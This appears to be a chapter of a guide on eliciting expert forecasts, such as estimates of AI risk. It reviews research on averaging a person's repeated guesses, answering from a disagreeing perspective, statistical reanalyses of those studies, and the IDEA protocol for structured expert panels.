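For guesses of 30 and 60, this gives 250 − 225 = 25, the square of the average's error of 5. On squared error, the average is never worse than picking one of the two guesses at random would be on average, but it can be worse than the first guess.

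### Immediate and delayed second guesses

In 2008, Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked people eight questions whose answers were percentages, such as what share of the world's airports are in the United States. They then asked, without warning, for a second, different guess. One group gave it immediately and the other three weeks later.

Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues (2014) repeated the experiment with psychology students in Leuven in a preregistered study, *Measuring the crowd within again*. They also tabulated two earlier attempts to replicate the immediate version, one by Hourihan and Benjamin and an unpublished one by Banker and McCoy. The errors below are mean squared errors in percentage points.

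| Study and delay | People | First guess | Average of two | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vul and Pashler, none | 255 | 555 | 508 | 8% |
| Hourihan and Benjamin, none | 170 | 502 | 484 | 4% |
| Banker and McCoy, none | 201 | 463 | 452 | 2% |
| Leuven replication, none | 471 | 589 | 541 | 8% |
| Vul and Pashler, three weeks | 173 | 542 | 447 | 18% |
| Leuven replication, three weeks | 140 | 517 | 467 | 10% |

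Averaging helped in every row, although Banker and McCoy's improvement could have been due to chance. The benefit of waiting is less certain. Waiting doubled the gain from averaging in the original experiment, but in Leuven the gain was 48 points without a delay and 50 with one. The Leuven students' delayed second guesses differed more from their first guesses, which should have helped, but they were also 72 points worse than the first guesses, while the immediate second guesses were only 26 points worse. FORRT's *Measuring the Crowd Within*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records the Leuven study as a success, which is fair for averaging but not for the extra gain from delay.

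The Leuven comparison also has weaknesses. The immediate group answered in a room with an experimenter, while the delayed group answered online. Steegen and colleagues chose their sample sizes to detect the gain from averaging, not a difference in that gain between the groups.

### A casino's guessing competition

A much larger dataset comes from a promotion by Holland Casino, a Dutch state-owned chain. In the last seven weeks of 2013, 2014 and 2015, visitors could guess how many objects a large transparent container held, and the closest guess won or shared €100,000. *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments* (Van Dolder and van den Assem, 2018) analyses the nearly 1.2 million guesses. About 60,000 people a year guessed more than once.

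Here, waiting did help. When players entered two guesses at the same moment, the squared error of the average was 16–18% below the mean of the two squared errors. When more than five weeks separated the guesses, the reduction was about 30%. The correlation between the guesses fell from over 0.8 to about 0.5. Players chose when to guess again, so those who waited may have differed from those who didn't, but the pattern was similar in all three years.

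Van Dolder and van den Assem also calculated how many different people's guesses you would need to average to match the accuracy of averaging several guesses by one person. Five guesses by one person were equivalent to one guess each from 1.4 to 1.7 people, and ten were equivalent to 1.6 to 2.0 people. Some of that gain came from learning, since players could talk to one another or find a better way of counting between guesses. Without learning, even an unlimited number of guesses was equivalent to only about 1.5 people. This implies that the variance of players' steady leanings was about twice the variance of their fluctuations, so the correlation r between guesses by the same player was about two-thirds. In general, unlimited guesses by one person are equivalent to 1/r people, or 1.25 for the expert with a correlation of 0.8.

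Allowing for very long delays raised the figure to between 1.75 and 1.99, still short of two people. Van Dolder and van den Assem expect the inner crowd to do even worse on most real questions, because their players all saw the same container, while experts also differ in what they have read and whom they work with. They recommend using the inner crowd mainly when only one person knows enough to make an estimate.

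Shared bias survived both kinds of averaging. In 2015, the geometric mean of 407,622 guesses was 86% too high.

### Arguing with the first guess

Waiting several weeks is often impractical, so Herzog and Hertwig tried to make the second guess different straight away. They called their method dialectical bootstrapping. People see their first estimate and follow four instructions:

1. Assume that the first estimate is wrong.
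2. Think of a few reasons why, including assumptions that could be mistaken.
3. Work out what those reasons imply, and in particular whether the estimate was too high or too low.
4. Make a second estimate from this new point of view.

Suppose an expert expects victims to report $50 billion of cyber-enabled crime losses to the FBI for 2031. When she looks for a mistake, she notices that she assumed AI would help attackers more than banks. If it helps banks as much, $50 billion is too high, so she makes a second estimate of $36 billion. The average of the two is $43 billion.

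Herzog and Hertwig tested the method on 101 students in Basel, who estimated the dates of 40 historical events. Fifty followed the instructions, and the other 51 simply estimated again without seeing their first answers. Averaging a student's two estimates reduced the error by 4.1% with the instructions and by 0.3% without them. Averaging a student's first estimate with another student's reduced it by 7.1%. Of the 50 students who followed the instructions, 12 ended up less accurate.

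The size of this advantage is in dispute. Chris White and John Antonakis reanalysed the data and found that students who simply estimated again gave exactly the same answer 20% of the time, compared with 1% for those who followed the instructions. Herzog and Hertwig had used each student's median gain across the questions, and exact repeats pull a median towards zero. With a measure that didn't depend on the repeats, White and Antonakis found no advantage for the instructions. Herzog and Hertwig's reply, *The crowd within and the benefits of dialectical bootstrapping* (2013), accepts that the result depends on the measure, but argues that reluctance to change one's mind is a real part of the problem, so a fair measure should include it. That defence is reasonable, but it leaves open whether the instructions make the average more accurate or mostly stop people from repeating themselves.

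People are also poor at using their two answers without help. Herzog and Hertwig (2014), in *Think Twice and Then*, showed 285 students their own two estimates for each of 20 questions and asked for a final one. The students were more likely to combine the estimates when they were far apart. When they did something else, such as picking the estimate they preferred, they did no better than a simple average. Organisers should therefore calculate the average themselves.

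### What expertise does to the gain

The participants in these experiments were mostly students and casino visitors guessing at things they knew little about. Fiechter and Kornell (2021), in *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within, are affected*, tested whether the gain persists when people are good at the task. They showed 63 online workers between 50 and 100 asterisks for two seconds and asked how many there were. Each worker did this 60 times, seeing the same six quantities in new arrangements. Another 62 workers first did 12 practice rounds, learning the right answer after each guess.

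Fiechter and Kornell fitted a curve to the errors, which gives the expected error of one guess and the level that the average of many guesses approaches. The figures are mean squared errors as a proportion of the true number:

| Workers | One guess | Many guesses by one person | One guess each from many people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without practice | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.045 |
| With practice | 0.026 | 0.021 | 0.003 |

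Practice cut the error of a single guess to about a fifth of what it had been. After practice, averaging repeated guesses from one person gave no gain distinguishable from zero, because the workers gave almost the same answer each time. Averaging across people still removed nearly all the error, because different workers erred in different directions.

Fiechter and Kornell conclude that experts should consult other experts instead of themselves. But the workers' expertise came from only twelve rounds of counting asterisks, and they became consistent because they saw the right answers. AI researchers have had no such feedback on their forecasts of catastrophe, so their answers may fluctuate as much as a novice's. Or they may be consistent for worse reasons, such as having given the same number in many interviews.

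### Probabilities

Most estimates of AI risk are probabilities. Unlike two guesses at a date or a count, two probabilities for a single event can't lie on opposite sides of the truth, which is either 0 or 1. The formula for any two guesses still applies because the Brier score is a squared error.

Litvinova, Herzog and colleagues, in *How the "Wisdom of the Inner Crowd" Can Boost Accuracy of Confidence*, give the example of someone deciding whether Sofia is the capital of Romania or Bulgaria. She is first 90% sure that it is Bulgaria, but when she answers again she is 70% sure that it is Romania, or 30% for Bulgaria. Her average is 60% for Bulgaria, which is the right answer. Her Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.01 for the first answer, 0.49 for the second and 0.16 for the average. Her first answer was best, but she had no way of knowing that, and tossing a coin to choose between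 her two answers would have given an expected score of 0.25.

Litvinova and colleagues analysed three sets of data in which people judged which of two American cities was larger, compared lines and shapes, or answered general knowledge questions, and gave their confidence twice. Averaging the two answers improved the Brier score in all three sets, although the answers typically had a correlation of between 0.5 and 0.85. Keeping the more confident answer made scores worse in every condition but one, where it made no clear difference. It did worst on trick questions, where most people were confidently wrong. In a test of the four instructions, also in the third set, they lowered the correlation from 0.85 to 0.77 and probably improved the average a little, but the data were also compatible with no improvement.

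One set came from an earlier experiment in *The effects of averaging subjective probability estimates between and within judges* (Ariely, Au and colleagues, 2000), which found that averaging the estimates of as few as two to six people brought a substantial improvement. Litvinova and colleagues describe the experiment's gain from averaging one person's answers as small by comparison.

None of these questions involved rare events, where averaging barely improves the Brier score. If an expert says 1% and later 3%, the averaged estimate improves on the mean of the two Brier scores by only 0.02²/4 = 0.0001. Organisers should also choose between the arithmetic mean and averaging through odds before they see the answers, or they could pick the result they prefer.

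### Experts who remember their number

An AI researcher who has published a 10% estimate of extinction risk will probably give 10% again. The correlation between her answers is then close to 1, and the formula gives almost no gain. Waiting three weeks won't help if journalists keep quoting the number to her or if she worries about looking inconsistent.

Organisers can promise to keep individual answers private, which removes one reason for an expert to repeat the published figure. They can also have her estimate the risk step by step the second time, and average the result with her direct estimate. They can use the four instructions, since these start from the answer she remembers, or ask her to answer as someone she often disagrees with. Organisers can use questions that resolve within a year to test whether these methods make answers more accurate or only different.

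An expert may also read an ill-defined question, such as the one about ransoms, one way in March and the other way in April. If her two answers are far apart, the organiser should ask what she had in mind each time before averaging them.

### Second guesses and changes of mind

Averaging an expert's two answers makes sense if both rest on the same information. If she has learned something in between, her second answer is an update, and averaging it with the first partly discards what she learned. In the earlier Bayes' theorem example, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 moved someone from 5% to 17%. Taking the geometric mean of the odds gives 9.5%, the answer they would have reached with a ratio of 2, so the organiser should use the 17% instead.

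Surveys and panels on AI risk have collected repeated answers, but often under conditions that mix random fluctuation with responses to new information. Delphi panellists see the group's answers before they revise their own. The audience at the Harvard event answered before and after hearing the speakers. AI Impacts asked researchers the same questions in 2022 and 2023, but AI had changed in the meantime, and a shift in the median doesn't show how much any one researcher's answers fluctuate.

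A standing panel could measure the fluctuation by repeating a few questions after two or three weeks, with the same background sheet and an instruction to ignore anything newer. If the experts' two answers typically differ by a factor of two, one expert's move from 5% to 8% over the following year would be weak evidence that she had changed her mind. A move from 5% to 40% would probably be a real update, and the organiser could ask her what caused it. If she names a development that others on the panel may have missed, the organiser should share it with them before they answer again.

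## Asking the expert to answer as someone who disagrees

An expert who answers the same question twice usually stays close to her first answer, so averaging the two rarely cancels her errors. Philippe Van de Calseyde and Emir Efendić proposed that she answer the second time as someone she often disagrees with would, and that the organiser then average the two estimates. Researchers have disagreed since 2024 about whether this makes estimates more accurate.

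### The original experiments

*Taking a Disagreeing Perspective Improves the Accuracy of People's Quantitative Estimates* (2022) introduced the method in five preregistered experiments, in which 6,425 adults in the United States and the United Kingdom made 53,086 estimates. Typical questions were what percentage of its own oil Saudi Arabia consumes (32.5% at the time) and how much the Liberty Bell weighs (2,080 pounds). Participants did not know at the start that they would answer twice. In the second round, some just guessed again. Others read an instruction that began "Now picture a friend whose views and opinions are very different from yours", which gave politics as an example of something they might disagree about, and then answered as that friend.

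Averages that included the friend's answer were more accurate than averages of two ordinary guesses. Any change of viewpoint might have had this effect, so another experiment included a friend with whom people often agreed. The researchers report in Behavioral Scientist's *Tap into the Wisdom of Your 'Inner Crowd'* that answering as the agreeing friend worked about as well as making an ordinary second guess. They also asked people for the most extreme answer that they, or the friend, would consider. People who pictured a disagreeing friend gave more extreme answers, and the researchers concluded that disagreement helps people move away from their first number.

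### Why the choice of questions matters

Fiechter (2024), in *Drawing Generalizable Conclusions From Multilevel Models*, reanalysed the data and argued that the benefit was an illusion. He objected that the original analysis treated a few questions as if they stood for all questions, but he had no complaint about how the experiments were run.

Suppose an experiment has six questions. Compared with an ordinary second guess, the friend's answer changes the gain from averaging by +260, +140, +80, −40, −60 and −80 points of squared error, for a mean of +50. If a thousand people answered each question, each figure might have a standard error of only 20, and the mean about 8. The benefit then looks certain for these six questions, but the results vary so much between questions that six others could easily have averaged zero. If the analyst treats the six as a sample of all the questions someone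 might ask, the standard error of the mean rises to about 55, which is larger than the benefit.

Statisticians handle this with random effects for questions. A random intercept lets questions differ in difficulty, and a random slope lets the instruction help on some questions and hurt on others. The 2022 analysis had random intercepts for questions but no random slopes. *Accounting for random slopes using cluster robust standard errors* (2026) explains that leaving out the slopes gives the same estimate of the effect but the wrong standard error. Analysts can then mistake chance for a real effect. When Fiechter added the slopes, he found no overall improvement from the disagreeing perspective.

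His result didn't show that the method was useless either. The original experiments had between 6 and 12 questions each. One of them, with 880 people and 10 questions, had only a 27% chance of detecting a benefit of 0.3 standard deviations under Fiechter's kind of model. *Taking a disagreeing perspective improves the accuracy of inner crowds*, an early poster on the work by van de Calseyde and Efendić, had reported a benefit of about that size. Recruiting more people would have raised that chance only a little, because the experiment had too few questions.

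### Difficult questions and easy ones

Van de Calseyde and Efendić (2025), in *Disagreeing Perspectives Enhance Inner-Crowd Wisdom for Difficult (but Not Easy) Questions*, accepted the criticism of their statistics and ran three new preregistered experiments with 2,884 people. Experiments 1a and 1b used 120 questions. Answering them all twice would have been too much for one person, so they divided them into 12 blocks of 10 and gave each person one block. Experiment 2 used 30 questions from the same pool. In the table, "gain" is the reduction in mean squared error from averaging, compared with the first guess alone.

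| Experiment | Correlation of the two answers, own / friend | Answers on opposite sides of the truth, own / friend | Gain, own / friend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 0.74 / 0.33 | 21% / 36% | 57 / 77 |
| 1b | 0.77 / 0.33 | 18% / 42% | 44 / 73 |
| 2 | 0.78 / 0.33 | 22% / 35% | 58 / 108 |

The instruction clearly made people's two answers more different, but its effect on accuracy was much less certain. The friend's answer gave the larger gain in all three experiments. Once the analysis allowed for differences between questions, though, only experiment 1b showed an advantage that chance could not easily explain, and only barely. The three experiments also didn't use independent samples of questions, since all the questions came from one pool of 120.

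The clearer finding was about difficulty. The researchers ranked the questions by the mean squared error of people's first guesses, so a question was difficult if first guesses tended to be far from the truth. They then counted the questions on which the friend's answer gave a bigger gain than an ordinary second guess:

| Questions | Experiment 1a | Experiment 1b | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
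| Easiest | 11 of 30 | 9 of 30 | 5 of 15 |
| Moderately easy | 12 of 30 | 21 of 30 | – |
| Moderately difficult | 20 of 30 | 14 of 30 | – |
| Most difficult | 20 of 30 | 22 of 30 | 13 of 15 |

The two experiments' results agree at the ends of the ranking but not in the middle. On moderately easy questions, answering as the friend did worse in one experiment and better in the other, although both had the same design.

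Experiments 1a and 1b are somewhat circular because the first guesses are used both to determine how difficult a question is and to calculate the gain. A question on which people happened to guess badly the first time would look difficult and also leave more room for improvement. Experiment 2 largely avoids this because the researchers ranked the questions by difficulty beforehand, using the earlier participants' answers. It also had the sharpest split between easy and difficult questions of the three experiments.

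An organiser who wants to use the method only on difficult questions has to identify them before knowing the answers, so she can't rank them by error. Van de Calseyde and Efendić also ranked the questions by how much people's first guesses varied and found the same pattern. A large panel could use that measure, since it needs many respondents but no answer key. For a single expert, the researchers suggest looking at how confident she is or how long she takes to answer, but they didn't test either. Confidence may be a poor guide. When Fujisaki, Yang and Ueda (2023), in *On an effective and efficient method for exploiting the wisdom*, asked Japanese students how confident they were in their answers to general knowledge questions, their confidence had no detectable relation to their accuracy.

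Answers can also vary because the question is ambiguous, as in the ransomware study, where most simulated panellists started from $165,000 and the human experts from $550,000. An organiser who thought the answers varied because the question was hard might ask each expert to answer again as someone who disagrees. If an expert imagined a colleague who had read the question the other way, the average of her two answers would be $357,500, which is wrong on both readings.

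### How far away the friend can be

Arithmetic explains much of the pattern. By Herzog and Hertwig's rule for second guesses, averaging improves on the first answer only if the truth lies more than a quarter of the way from the first answer towards the second. Suppose an expert expects victims to report $50 billion of cyber-enabled crime losses to the FBI for 2031, then answers $90 billion when she imagines being someone who disagrees. The average is $70 billion, which is closer to the truth than her first answer only if losses exceed $60 billion. An ordinary second guess of $58 billion would give an average of $54 billion, which is closer than her first answer if losses exceed $52 billion.

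A distant second answer therefore helps only when the first one was badly wrong, and it also has to move in the right direction. If the first answer is off by e, the second moves by d, and a share q of such moves go towards the truth, then the expected gain in squared error is:

expected gain = (2q − 1) × e × d − d²/4

If 70% of moves go in the right direction, a move of 10 points helps when the first answer was off by more than about 6 points, while a move of 30 points helps only when it was off by more than about 19. Gaertig and Simmons (2021), in *The Psychology of Second Guesses*, found that between 52% and 64% of ordinary second guesses moved in the right direction, depending on the study. At 60%, the thresholds double to about 13 and 38 points. The share of moves in the right direction probably rises with the size of the error, since someone whose estimate is far too high has more room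 to improve by lowering it. This is another reason to expect the method to do better on difficult questions.

The same trade-off applies to averages over many experts. The previous section's error formula assumed that both guesses were equally accurate. If their random errors have standard deviations s₁ and s₂ instead, but they share the same bias b, then:

mean squared error of the average = b² + (s₁² + s₂² + 2 × r × s₁ × s₂)/4

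This example uses the earlier expert, who has a bias of 10 and a standard deviation of 20. It assumes that the correlation between the errors in her first and second guesses is 0.8 when she guesses again as herself and 0.33 when she answers as a friend who disagrees. The 0.33 is the correlation between answers in the 2025 experiments.

| Second answer | Its standard deviation | Mean squared error of the average |
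|---|---|---|
| None | – | 500 |
| Her own | 20 | 460 |
| Her friend's | 20 | 366 |
| Her friend's | 25 | 439 |
| Her friend's | 30 | 524 |

The lower correlation helps a lot if the friend's answers are as good as the expert's own. Once the standard deviation of the friend's answers exceeds about 26, she would do better to guess again as herself, and above about 29 she would do better to keep her first answer. Bias can eliminate the advantage faster. If the friend's answers are on average 40 too high, the average of the two has a bias of 25, which alone adds 625 to the mean squared error.

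Adding wrong answers on purpose can still work if the organiser controls their direction. *Promoting Erroneous Divergent Opinions Increases the Wisdom of Crowds* describes a method that reduced a crowd's error by anchoring half the people on a low number and half on a high one, so that their errors could cancel. An organiser who asks experts to answer as a friend who disagrees can't control which way their answers move, and on some questions nearly all of them move the same way.

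### Near the ends of the scale

In the last of their 2022 experiments, Van de Calseyde and Efendić asked questions such as what percentage of American adults own a cell phone (the answer was 95%). On these questions, people who answered as a disagreeing friend had less accurate averages than people who guessed again or answered as an agreeing friend.

Suppose the right answer is 95% and an expert first says 85%. A second guess of 90% would improve her average to 87.5%. But a friend with very different views can't be far above 85%, because the scale stops at 100%, so the friend's answer has to be far below, perhaps 40%. Averaging that with her first guess gives 62.5%, which increases her error from 10 points to 32.5.

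Gaertig and Simmons point out that people tend to underestimate very large quantities and overestimate very small ones, so their first guesses at extreme percentages are usually too close to the middle. A good second guess would be closer to the end of the scale, but answering as a friend who disagrees moves the guess further towards the middle.

In their own nine studies, with 8,465 people, Gaertig and Simmons found the opposite pattern for a different prompt. They asked half the people to decide, before guessing again, whether their first guess was too high or too low. This made the second guess more likely to move further from the middle of the scale. In one study, half the questions had answers between 30% and 70%, and the others had answers below 20% or above 80%. Deciding on a direction lowered how often the average of the two guesses beat the first guess from 50.9% to 47.9% on the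 moderate questions, but raised it from 53.1% to 57.9% on the extreme ones.

An organiser might therefore prefer the "too high or too low?" question for quantities near 0% or 100%, and asking experts to answer as a disagreeing friend for quantities in the middle that people know little about. Choosing between the two methods requires a rough idea of the answer, which is easier to have for phone ownership than for AI risk.

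### Errors in a crowd's second answers

The experiments so far measured how averaging one person's answers affects their accuracy, but a group's organiser also wants to know how the instructions affect the group's answers as a whole. *From inner diversity to outer crowds* (2026) reanalyses existing data, mostly from earlier experiments by the same researchers, and compares the error of the crowd's first and second answers on each question. Simply repeating the questions barely changed the error. Asking people to answer from a disagreeing perspective shifted their answers and spread them out. This made the crowd more accurate on some questions and less accurate on others, with no improvement on average.

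Dialectical bootstrapping, the four-step method in which people look for reasons their first answer might be wrong, made the crowd less accurate, which the paper attributes to greater bias. Gaertig and Simmons's results suggest a possible cause. The method's third step asks whether the first estimate was too high or too low, and in their first five studies this question made second guesses more extreme. The correct answers in those studies were mostly moderate, and first guesses were already too extreme 74% to 78% of the time.

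The reanalysis doesn't directly contradict the 2025 findings, because it doesn't test the average of a person's two answers. A second answer can be worse than the first and still improve the average. But the reanalysis is evidence against the common hope that a panel will give better estimates if its organisers tell people to think differently and then use the new answers.

The 2026 reanalysis also shows how much results depend on the list of questions. Fujisaki and colleagues had asked people to make their second estimate by considering how "people in general" would answer. In their experiment with 20 questions, averaging the two estimates helped 24 of 28 students and beat both dialectical bootstrapping and plain repetition. The reanalysis found that this instruction improved the crowd's accuracy on a set of 20 questions but not on a related set of 8. Fiechter's objection also applies to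 Fujisaki and colleagues' comparison, because they used random intercepts for people and questions but no random slopes.

After seeing both of their estimates, the students gave a final answer and rated their confidence again. Confidence rose under all three methods, but the final answers were detectably more accurate than the first ones only with the "people in general" method. This is a concern for expert panels, because an expert who answers as someone who disagrees may become more attached to her original view while believing she has tested it.

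### Half a per cent and an imagined 30%

Many estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe are close to 0%. Suppose an expert puts the chance of a catastrophe by 2050 at 0.5%. When asked to answer as a colleague she often disagrees with, she pictures someone who is very worried and answers 30%. The arithmetic mean of the two estimates is 15.25%, while the geometric mean of their odds gives 4.4%.

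One method raises her estimate thirtyfold and the other ninefold, although she has learned nothing new about AI. A colleague who started at 30% and imagined her as his opponent would end up with the same two estimates.

By the quarter-way rule, the arithmetic mean would earn a better average Brier score than her first answers only if more than 7.9% of the events happened, over a long list of similar questions to which she answered 0.5%. Averaging through odds would do better if more than 2.5% did. Nobody has such a list of catastrophes, so the result depends on a choice of average that no outcome can show to be right. If organisers use the method for rare events at all, averaging through odds is safer, because an exaggerated opponent distorts the average less. An imagined opponent at 60% would raise the arithmetic mean to about 30%, but the average through odds to only 8%.

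The method behaves even more oddly in a panel. Suppose eight experts say 0.5% and two say 30%. The panel's mean is 6.4%, or 1.2% using the geometric mean of odds. If everyone then correctly guesses the other camp's estimate and averages it with their own, all ten arrive at 15.25%, or 4.4% using odds. The disagreement is gone, and the two worried experts count for as much as the other eight. If the camps had been equal in size, the panel's average would have stayed the same, but the disagreement would still have vanished. Publishing only the final answers would make it look as if the experts had persuaded one another.

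### What can be inferred about AI forecasts

A limited search found no test of answering as someone who disagrees on forecasts about AI, with subject experts, or on ambiguous questions. Van de Calseyde and Efendić's experiments asked online adults questions with known answers, and in the 2025 experiments all the answers were percentages. Applying their results to expert estimates of AI risk therefore involves some guesswork.

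Some features of AI forecasting favour asking experts to answer as someone who disagrees with them. The questions are difficult, and experts' answers vary widely. Experts who have published a number tend to repeat it, and answering as someone else lets them give a different one without appearing to contradict themselves. Some quantities, such as next year's losses to cybercrime or the share of companies that will use AI agents, are unlikely to be near zero or at the top of a scale. For these, the conditions resemble those in which the method helped.

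The conditions under which this method works don't hold for the probability of extinction, because most estimates are close to the end of the scale and the wording is often open to more than one reading. Unlike the study participants, AI experts also already know their opponents' numbers. A sceptic who thinks of Geoffrey Hinton will probably recall his 10–20% and give that as her second answer, in which case the organiser would learn more by asking Hinton.

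An expert who doesn't know her opponent's view may invent a poor version of it. Eyal, Steffel and Epley, in *Perspective Mistaking*, conclude from 25 experiments that understanding another person's mind accurately requires learning that person's perspective instead of imagining it. Van de Calseyde and Efendić can't say whether their participants pictured a friend or just typed a very different number. They suggest having people name the person and write out that person's reasoning before answering. For AI risk, the expert should also write down what the opponent takes the question to mean. If she means extinction and her opponent means any permanent loss of control, the organiser should ask two separate questions and not average the answers.

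A language model can supply real objections where no human opponent is available. In *Conversing with a disagreeing LLM improves people’s inaccurate predictions*, 807 adults made 4,564 predictions about whether events would happen. They explained their reasoning to a model that either supported or criticised it, and then gave a final prediction. Among people whose first predictions were wrong, those who had talked to the critical model ended up more accurate than those who had talked to the supportive one. But talking to a model made people less accurate if their first predictions were already accurate.

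This resembles the split between difficult and easy questions, and some of it is almost unavoidable. If a forecaster gives an event a 70% chance, almost any argument that lowers her number will look helpful if the event doesn't happen and harmful if it does. She can't tell beforehand which will happen, so the overall effect depends on how often first predictions are wrong and whether the model's objections are better in those cases.

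Experts can also use the disagreeing perspective without averaging the two estimates. The expert who says 0.5% might write down why her opponent says 30% and notice that the opponent expects AI systems to run military logistics by 2040, a possibility she had not considered. If she finds it plausible, she can raise her own estimate by as much as she thinks it deserves, say to 2%. The organiser records the original estimate, the opponent's number and the revision separately. On questions that resolve within a year, such as cybercrime losses, the organiser can then compare the errors of the original estimates, the revisions and the simple averages.

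## Running a group through the IDEA protocol

An expert who imagines an opponent may get the opponent's reasons wrong. Experts on a panel can hear those reasons from real opponents, but they may also drift towards whoever speaks most confidently. The IDEA protocol is meant to keep the exchange of reasons and remove the pressure to agree. Experts answer privately, see one another's answers, discuss them and answer privately again. The organiser then averages the second answers.

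Researchers at the University of Melbourne developed the protocol after the Australian government asked for help with biosecurity decisions. Others have since used it in conservation, defence and geopolitical forecasting, and Murray and colleagues follow it in their models of AI-enabled cyberattacks.

### Recruiting and briefing the group

In *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, Hemming, Burgman and colleagues recommend groups of 10 to 20 people, because accuracy improves little beyond 6 to 12 members. Members need to understand the questions but should otherwise vary in age, training and specialism, so that they don't all make the same mistakes.

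Reputation is a poor guide to accuracy. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) describes a study in which 76 people predicted 14 measurements on the Great Barrier Reef, such as water temperature and the density of starfish. Neither years of experience nor self-rated expertise was meaningfully related to accuracy. Participants nominated 85 men and 37 women as experts, but the women's 80% ranges contained the truth 81% of the time and the men's only 61%, partly because the women gave wider ranges.

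Many people drop out. Of the 305 people invited to the reef study, 58 completed both rounds. At that rate, an organiser who wants ten people at the end would need to invite more than 50.

The briefing pack contains a plain statement of the purpose, a timetable, a consent form, instructions and a few practice questions. At least two specialists from outside the group check the wording. The organiser normally holds back background data until after the first answers, unless experts need it to understand the question, because people anchor on any number they see. For the ransomware question, that would mean withholding the $550,000 payment figure until experts had written down their first estimates.

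At an opening meeting, usually by phone or video, the organiser goes through the questions and asks participants not to discuss them with one another yet, to keep their errors as independent as possible. Participants can consult anyone else.

### Private estimates and rescaled ranges

Experts get about two weeks to answer the four-part question for each quantity. For the probability of a one-off event, IDEA drops the fourth part, the confidence rating, and uses the lowest and highest values mainly to make them consider evidence on both sides.

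The analyst then looks for slips, such as 0.05 entered for 5%, and checks them with the expert. Next comes the rescaling of ranges to a common confidence level, so that nobody mistakes a cautious expert for an ignorant one. Suppose three experts estimate how many serious AI incidents a regulator will log next year, and the analyst rescales their ranges to 80%:

| Expert | Lowest, best, highest | Stated confidence | Range at 80% |
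|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20, 30, 50 | 50% | 14 to 62 |
| B | 15, 30, 55 | 80% | 15 to 55 |
| C | 2, 10, 25 | 50% | 0 to 34 |

Expert A's original range is narrower than B's only because A was less sure that it contained the truth. Once both ranges are adjusted to 80% confidence, A's is wider. The formula puts C's lower end at −2.8, so the analyst raises it to zero.

Rescaling can also misrepresent what people believe. In *Improving expert forecasts in reliability*, Hemming, Armstrong and colleagues describe an Australian defence study in which experts forecast losses of an aircraft that Australia's forces had never flown. The experts often thought in whole aircraft, and when the analysts widened their ranges to 90% confidence, some became too wide to be useful. Experts therefore need to see the rescaled ranges and correct them in the second round if they don't match their beliefs.

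Each expert receives a graph of everyone's best guesses and ranges, labeled by codename, along with the group's average and any written comments. The codenames let experts see whether they are outliers without learning which estimates came from professors and which from students.

### Discussion and second estimates

The facilitator starts with the questions on which answers differ most, and asks what would have to happen for the highest or lowest estimates to be right. This makes people consider evidence against their own view. It also exposes questions that people have read differently. In the defence study, one question had two equally valid readings, so the organisers split it in two. Two of the 14 reef questions were still ambiguous after the agencies that collect the reef data had reviewed them.

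One reef question asked how many crown-of-thorns starfish an observer would count during a two-minute tow behind a boat. In one group, the average of the first answers was 10.16, although all but one participant had said 0.5 or less. After the discussion, three people revised their answers and the average fell to 0.32, close to the true figure of 0.14. Such outliers can be simple mistakes. One participant in the study replaced an answer of 60 with 0.6, having apparently confused the number of starfish with the percentage of coral cover.

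The median of the group's first answers would already have been 0.5 or less, so the group could have achieved much of this improvement without any discussion. But the organiser can't tell from a median whether the person with the outlying answer misread the question or knows something the others don't.

After the discussion, everyone answers again in private, so nobody has to defend a change of mind or admit to ignoring a senior colleague's argument. The organiser leaves out the answers of anyone who dropped out after the first round, sends the results to the group for a final check, and publishes the individual answers with the average.

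IDEA usually averages the experts' lowest values, best guesses and highest values separately. For the three experts above, this gives 23 incidents, with a range of 10 to 50. The method is easy to explain, but it can conceal disagreement. If one expert's range is 10 to 20 and another's is 80 to 90, the average range is 45 to 55, which lies outside both. Averaging the experts' probability distributions instead would keep both clusters. In their guide, Hemming and colleagues acknowledge that averaging distributions performed better in analyses of 73 earlier elicitations.

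### Delphi, Sheffield and IDEA

IDEA combines the private rounds of the Delphi method with the open discussion of the Sheffield method, which O'Hagan helped develop. In the Sheffield method, experts first write down their own judgments, then discuss them and agree on one probability distribution. This distribution should describe what an impartial observer would believe after hearing the whole discussion.

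| | Delphi | Sheffield | IDEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact between experts | Through the organiser only | Open discussion | Open discussion after private answers |
| Revision | Two or more rounds | During the discussion | One private second round |
| Final result | Usually the last round's average or median | A distribution the group agrees on | Average of the second answers |
| Main weakness | Misreadings can survive every round | Pressure to agree | Averages can mix different views |

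Many modern Delphi studies allow more exchange than this and don't aim for consensus, so the boundary with IDEA isn't sharp.

Hanea, Burgman and colleagues argue in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements* that consensus is hard to check or reproduce, and that groups seeking it are prone to overconfidence and groupthink. An agreed number also hides how far apart the experts' estimates were. If three experts start at 1%, 5% and 40%, a policymaker who sees only an agreed 10% can't tell that one of them thinks the risk is four times as high.

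But groups that work towards a joint answer can do well. Stafford, in *The wisdom of deliberative crowds*, describes a 2018 experiment in which groups of five beat the average of a much larger crowd after a brief conversation. In a 2025 experiment, groups of four estimated quantities in online chatrooms. Half watched a video telling them to share their numbers, and half watched one telling them to break the problem into parts. Groups that broke it into parts were more accurate, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, but people who did the same alone didn't get this benefit. Stafford notes that 30 groups in each condition were too few for a well-powered test.

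These results suggest a compromise for IDEA in which the group agrees on how to break a risk into steps and what each step means, and then each expert estimates the steps privately.

### What the trials found

Researchers tested the full protocol in a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, began in 2011. *The Intelligence Game* (Wintle, Mascaro et al., 2012) reports on the first year, when seven groups of 6 to 10 people forecast events such as whether Australia would transfer uranium to India by a given date. The three American groups' Brier scores were 10% better than the tournament's baseline, an unweighted average of analysts' forecasts, and the four Australian groups' scores were 51% better. The Australian groups were more diverse, which might explain the difference, but they also answered different questions. A prediction market that the same team ran beat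 the baseline by 47%.

In *Investigate Discuss Estimate Aggregate for structured expert judgement*, Hanea, McBride and colleagues (2017) also conclude that IDEA did well compared with a plain average and a prediction market, although some of the differences were not statistically significant.

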